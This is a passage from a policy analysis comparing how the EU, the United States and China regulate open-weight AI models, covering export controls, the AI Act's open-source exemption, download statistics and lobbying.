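Under the rule, American chipmakers may lose sales, and data centres in friendly countries have to investigate their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Companies can still try smuggling, front companies or Chinese chips. According to Truth on the Market, the White House alleges that Moonshot used controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Thailand is one of five countries newly subject to a licence requirement for chips.

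The rule shares a legal weakness with the June directive against Anthropic, because the bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity and later backed a bill to expand its powers, as WilmerHale notes.

For a while, the United States claimed much broader authority under its diffusion rule, which applied American law to the weights of very powerful closed models if they were trained or modified on American-controlled chips anywhere in the world. The November rule removed that claim, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

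### Does restriction move users to another country's models?

Even a rule that works inside one country may achieve little if people elsewhere switch to a foreign model. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't train a frontier model and will build on an open one, so shutting down open development in the United States would probably not slow China and would spread Chinese models instead. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the Chinese approach to Huawei's in telecoms, where profit and dependence come from what surrounds the free product.

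Users do switch models. Singapore moved SEA-LION to a Qwen base. HUMAIN trained an Arabic model from scratch in 2025 and a year later built its flagship on a MiniMax model. But no government had taken the alternatives away in either case. Huxiu attributes the appeal of Chinese models mostly to low cost, permissive licences and good coverage of smaller languages. These cases suggest that switching is easy, as the argument assumes, but not that restrictions cause it.

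The June directive against Anthropic is a closer test, although it concerned closed models. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned about an America that could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A Lawfare article points to GLM-5.2 and a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Qwen, both of which appeared within days of the shutdown. Both must have been in preparation earlier, so the timing proves little. Chinese models had about 61% of OpenRouter's traffic by mid-2026, but they were already gaining before June. The directive probably made some customers look for a model nobody could switch off, though nobody has shown how many moved.

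Supporters of some restriction answer that it need not ban all open models, a step Tech Policy Press also opposes. If a government held back only the few models best at hacking, most users would lose little. A translation service in Jakarta could use last spring's model, while an attacker would have to wait for the newer one. Just Security also concedes that export controls may buy time.

Blocking a release delays attackers only until another developer publishes an equally dangerous model. If Beijing had stopped only K3's release in July, attackers would have had Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by the end of August, a delay of about a month. In October, Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 the best open model for cyberattack. If Beijing had stopped both releases, attackers would have had to wait for another developer to catch up, and American open models are generally weaker.

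The displacement argument is therefore strong against American limits on American open models, because users can already download better Chinese ones. It is much weaker against Chinese limits on the strongest Chinese models, because users would have no equally good alternative to download.

Nobody seems to have measured whether delaying a release leads to fewer attacks. The argument that it does is based on AISI's view that defenders can use the lag, and on demonstrations such as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits. Defenders also have to use the extra months well, and many hospitals and small firms take longer than that to install an update. DeepSeek's planned criteria could lengthen such delays, but probably only by weeks if Moonshot and Z.ai keep publishing.

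## Why did the three governments take different paths?

Published weights are equally hard to recall in all three places, so the technology can't explain why the three governments treat them differently. The differences might instead come from each government's existing laws, its industrial position, the danger it worries about most, or lobbying. In hindsight, people can make any of these explanations fit almost any policy, so it is fairer to ask what each would have led someone to expect, and then look for cases where something else happened.

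| Explanation | What the EU should do | What the US should do | What China should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Put duties on whoever brings a model to market | Leave published information alone | License public services and plan for the industry |
| Industrial position | Regulate foreign developers, help the few local ones | Waver between its closed laboratories and its chip and cloud companies | Back open release while chips are short |
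| Main danger | Limit models that could harm many people | Restrict if it fears misuse, promote American models if it fears dependence | Control anything that helps people avoid censorship |
| Lobbying | Favour whoever has the ear of the big member states | Do little, because rich companies disagree | Listen to companies in private |

### The law each government already had

The AI Act borrows its terms from European product-safety law, which puts duties on whoever places a product such as a toy or a lift on the market. Under the Act, Moonshot is a "provider" and must keep technical documentation, much as a lift manufacturer must. But product-safety law gave the EU little reason to regulate general-purpose models, because it starts from what a product is for and these models have no particular purpose. The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no duties for them.

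After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added rules for foundation models to the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy opposed them in a joint paper of November 2023, arguing that the Act regulates applications of AI, where the risks lie, and should not regulate the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* examines whether the final rules depart from the Act's original risk-based design. They do to some extent, because they use a threshold of 10^25 training operations, which depends on how a model was trained rather than how it will be used.

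American law fits the prediction better, because the export rules exclude published information and no federal law fills the gap. But the government used the same body of law in the 1990s to stop people from publishing encryption programs, and Commerce used it in June 2026 to take two of Anthropic's closed models offline. So American law made it easy for the government to leave open weights alone but didn't require it to.

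As its existing law would suggest, China had a gap in its rules on model weights. Regulators licensed chatbots from 2023, but developers didn't need permission to post weights on foreign websites. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry partly closed the gap with a single announcement. The government could have made such an announcement years earlier, so existing law doesn't explain why it waited.

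### Who builds open models, and who uses them

Chinese developers now supply most of the open models that others build on. Stanford HAI found that Chinese models led only narrowly in downloads in the year to August 2025, but by a wide margin in the number of new models built on them that September. Later counts come from Hugging Face (2026) and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 language models.

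| Measure | Period | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads on Hugging Face (Stanford HAI) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Not given |
| Downloads on Hugging Face (Hugging Face) | Year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Not given |
| Downloads of tracked language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| New derivative models (Stanford HAI) | September 2025 | 63% | Not given | Not given |
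| New derivatives of tracked models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | 4% |

The first two rows calculate China's share from different bases, so they don't show that it more than doubled in six months. About half the downloads on the site are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, which probably explains why both shares in Stanford's data are so low. The change is real within Lambert and Brand's own data, where Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's first models were popular, to 4% two years later.

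Alibaba claims much larger numbers for Qwen. According to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. That would average 500 million a month, over three times what Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in February. Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes, lists 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Qwen leads on either count, though Alibaba may be including more kinds of model and more download sites.

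Download counts are a poor guide to who uses the strongest models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and automated systems download small models repeatedly. When Lambert and Brand compare large models only with others of similar size, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super do exceptionally well, while DeepSeek V3.2 falls short. The figures therefore support concerns about who supplies the models that developers routinely build on better than concerns about whose models help hackers.

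Much of the difference comes from China, where developers had commercial reasons to publish their models and the state had reasons to let them. One reason is that the models cost relatively little to give away. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a survey by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, cites DeepSeek's disclosure that R1 cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia chips. That figure covers only R1's reasoning training, and DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the base model, but even the total is small by American standards. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use.

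Open models can also help Chinese chipmakers, because a chipmaker gains a ready market if its hardware runs a model that people already use. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026, Sharma writes.

Industrial position explains the October proposal less well. Beijing moved to control its best models just as they were spreading fastest. It may well have done so because China now has something worth protecting, but few people would have predicted the move from industrial position alone.

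In the United States, the clearest change came after DeepSeek's success. In 2024 the Commerce Department wanted to monitor open weights and wait for evidence. A year later the AI Action Plan promoted them, and the following month OpenAI released its first open-weight language models in almost six years. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* quotes the Stanford researchers' view that DeepSeek "likely played a pivotal role" in making Washington accept the risks. DeepSeek's influence is hard to confirm because it released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office, and a new administration might have changed course anyway. Industrial interest does not explain the June directive, which hurt a leading American company and helped its rivals.

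The EU's strict rules and its exemption for open models both seem to fit its position in the industry. Most of the companies bound by the rules are foreign, so strict rules burden Europe less, and the exemption helps the few European ones. However, the exemption is equally available to foreign companies such as Alibaba, and a European developer would face the heaviest duties as soon as it trained a large enough model.

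### What Europe pays for

The EU also spends public money on open models, mostly by giving developers time on supercomputers. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and its member states, runs a network of "AI factories", where start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. It had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. The Latvian company Tilde, for example, won 2 million chip-hours on Finland's LUMI supercomputer in a Commission competition. In September 2025 it published TildeOpen, an open model for European languages. The model has 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

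A larger project, OpenEuroLLM, began in February 2025 with 20 research institutes, companies and computing centres and a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays a little over half. It aims to build open models that cover all the EU's official languages. The budget is more than the cost of renting chips for Kimi K3's training run, but it has to cover several years of work by 20 organisations, so the project is unlikely to produce a rival to K3. Its models could still be useful. Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models from their own region because those suit their languages and technical needs.

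The EU's strategies are more ambitious than its projects. In 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European, with a focus on open-source AI. This could help developers more than research grants, because ministries that buy support for open models become paying customers. Neither plan reserves the gigafactories' computing power for models that their developers will publish.

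Mistral is Europe's closest equivalent to an open frontier developer. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model came close behind the best Chinese open models in Stanford's ranking that month, which was based on people's blind comparisons of answers. It and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were the only non-Chinese models among the 25 listed. It did worse on a combined index of standard tests, scoring 40 against 66 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the advantage of reasoning at length before it answers.

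Mistral Large 3's licence meets the AI Act's test for openness, while K3's probably doesn't. By the usual formula for estimating training compute, Mistral Large 3 would cross the systemic-risk threshold only if Mistral had trained it on about 40 trillion tokens or more. If it stayed below that, Mistral gets the exemption it wanted in 2023.

Mistral AI wants lighter rules from the EU, and its policy paper *European AI* also asks for joint doctorates between universities and companies and a scheme to keep AI researchers in Europe. Both requests would help closed developers as much as open ones.

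### What each government fears

The United States is the most permissive of the three governments even though it worries about misuse. It tests models for hacking and weapons risks but has exempted American open models from its voluntary reviews. American officials also fear that the world will come to depend on Chinese models, and this offsets their concern about misuse because the obvious remedy is more American open models.

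Fear of dependence explains the restrictions on Chinese models as well. In the annual defence bill of December 2025, Congress ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Sharma reports that seven senators have since asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the cost of removing Huawei's equipment from American networks. Propaganda is a related worry. According to the Manhattan Institute, government testers found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models, even in English and when run from downloaded weights.

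Fear explains China's path least well. A government that fears losing political control should dislike weights that anyone can retrain to discuss Tiananmen Square. But releases continued after R1 came out, although Webster notes that observers have predicted a clampdown ever since. The controls Beijing did propose did little about political speech, which fits Webster's view that dissidents with an open model would not worry Beijing much.

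In Europe, fear led lawmakers to refuse an exemption in the AI Act for open models with systemic risk, although Mistral hoped to build models of that size. Industry liked this part of the Act least. Europeans now worry about dependence too, especially since Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026, but this worry affects the EU's spending more than its rules.

Official declarations are a weak guide to a government's policy on open weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that the United States was not among the 64 signatories that endorsed open-source AI for the public at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Five months later, the United States was promoting open weights.

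### How the European exemption came about

The EU's rules on open models took their final shape in about a month of negotiation at the end of 2023. The Council, which represents the member states, had agreed its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own the following June, calling for binding duties for "foundation models", the large models on which others build. The Council and Parliament then had to agree on one text, with the Commission's help.

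Over the summer Mistral, founded that April, opened a lobbying office in Brussels. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs said to have influence with President Macron, took charge of its relations with the EU. American companies lobbied too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft came to meet senior policymakers, and that industry accounted for 86% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI that year. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has an interest in the result, but meetings are fairly easy to count.

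The talks nearly collapsed on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models at a technical meeting. Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes the three countries' opposition as a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha feared that strict rules would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors.

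Ten days later, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described what the three countries proposed instead, a code of conduct with no penalties at first. Developers would publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and bias test results, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, reporting for Reuters, called the push "an apparent effort to support local startups".

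The final talks began on 6 December and lasted more than 36 hours in total. A compromise text that circulated on 7 December kept Parliament's binding duties and the 10^25 threshold, but exempted free and open-source models from most of the duties. The exemption, as summarised in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), already had much the same limits as in the final law. Negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act on 8 December.

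The three governments did not get their main demand, since the duties are binding. They did get a code of practice as a way to comply, and a first year in which the Commission couldn't fine anyone. Together these are close to what their paper had asked for. Much of Parliament's approach survived, so Corporate Europe Observatory's (2024) conclusion that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the big American companies "captured" the process seems too strong.

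It isn't publicly clear who drafted the exemption, and some advocates of open source disliked it. Earlier in 2023, Open Future, a European think tank that supports digital openness, had joined open-source developers in arguing for light duties on all models and heavier ones on the most advanced. The Act already set duties this way. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Paul Keller objects that the extra exemption lets developers document open models less thoroughly than closed ones, which rewards companies that use an open licence but ignore its spirit. He thinks the exemption saves well-run open projects little work, because they document their models anyway.

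Mistral gave its critics another argument in February 2024, two weeks before Parliament's final vote on the Act, when it launched its best model as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. The company had been defending its own freedom to choose how to release its models as much as open source.

Lobbying resumed over the Code of Practice. By April 2025 the US government had joined in, and its mission in Brussels had sent a letter objecting to the Code, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

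### American companies on both sides

In Europe, the most prominent local developers and three large governments took the same position, while American companies have been divided since at least December 2023. PYMNTS's *Europe’s AI Legislation Exempts Open-Source Models* reports that just before the EU's deal, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance to promote open-source AI, with Intel, Oracle and the Linux Foundation among its members. By the time of the industry letters of July 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft also supported open-source AI.

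The split mostly follows what each company sells. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and it has become the strongest contributor of open models to Hugging Face among the big technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. The Manhattan Institute notes that the two companies also have reason to worry that publishing even their older models would make distillation easier. Some companies have interests on both sides. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and also rents out servers on which customers run open models.

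Congress has so far passed neither a testing requirement for open models nor a general ban on Chinese ones. Lobbying money on both sides may help explain this, but the evidence is weak because Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects. The administration's exemption for American open models pleased Nvidia and also suited officials who wanted to compete with China. People outside the government cannot easily tell whether Nvidia's interests or competition with China mattered more.

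Chinese companies lobby less publicly. The Commerce Ministry consulted leading developers before it published its draft, which promises nearly automatic licences for open releases. That looks like a concession to the developers, although the ministry may have wanted this policy anyway.

### Governments that disagree with themselves

None of the three governments has a single view. The Trump administration encourages open weights in general, but it has also reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" (Sharma). An official can consistently want American open models and oppose Chinese ones, but many of the American companies these measures would punish are ones the administration wants to help.

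Chinese ministries have different responsibilities and seem to have different goals. In September 2024 the Foreign Ministry announced a plan to share open-weight models and expertise with developing countries, Osaji writes. Two years later the Commerce Ministry was drafting controls on the best of those models. Successful developers can also face restrictions. After DeepSeek's V3 model attracted wide attention, China's premier invited the company's founder to a high-level meeting, but some DeepSeek executives have reportedly faced limits on travel, according to Stanford HAI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* predicts a compromise in which the rules depend on a model's risk.

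The EU's disagreements are more visible because its institutions negotiate partly in public. France, Germany and Italy fought Parliament over the AI Act in 2023, and members of Parliament have since pressed the Commission to enforce it more strictly. The Commission also has two roles that can conflict. It funds European open models and wants public bodies to buy them, but its AI Office may one day have to fine the company that makes the best one.

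### Which explanation accounts for most

Industrial position seems to explain most of the difference, mainly because it accounts for policy changes that existing law can't. When the Council agreed its position in December 2022, it was willing to apply some of the Act's requirements to general-purpose AI, and Mistral did not yet exist. Eleven months later, European law had not changed, but France had a promising developer in Mistral and opposed binding rules for such models. Similarly, American officials became much more enthusiastic about open weights after DeepSeek's success, although American law on published information stayed much the same.

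Existing law explains the form of each policy, including why the EU requires documentation from providers and why both Washington and Beijing turned to export controls. The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of industrial position, because companies lobby for what their position makes profitable. Lobbying probably had an independent effect on details, such as the AI Act's relief from paperwork. It works best where local companies agree.

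Fear of misuse, rather than industrial interest, explains how governments treat the strongest models. The EU still applies its heaviest duties to open models trained with more than 10^25 operations, even though this could hurt Mistral. The main American testing bills and the Chinese draft both set the threshold at 10^26, although the two countries' industries are very different.

If this ranking is right, the policies are less settled than the legal texts suggest. France would have less reason to defend the European exemption if Mistral stopped publishing its best models. Much of the American support for open weights is a response to Chinese releases, so it could fade if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. Beijing has less to gain from free releases once Chinese developers can get enough chips to serve foreign customers themselves.
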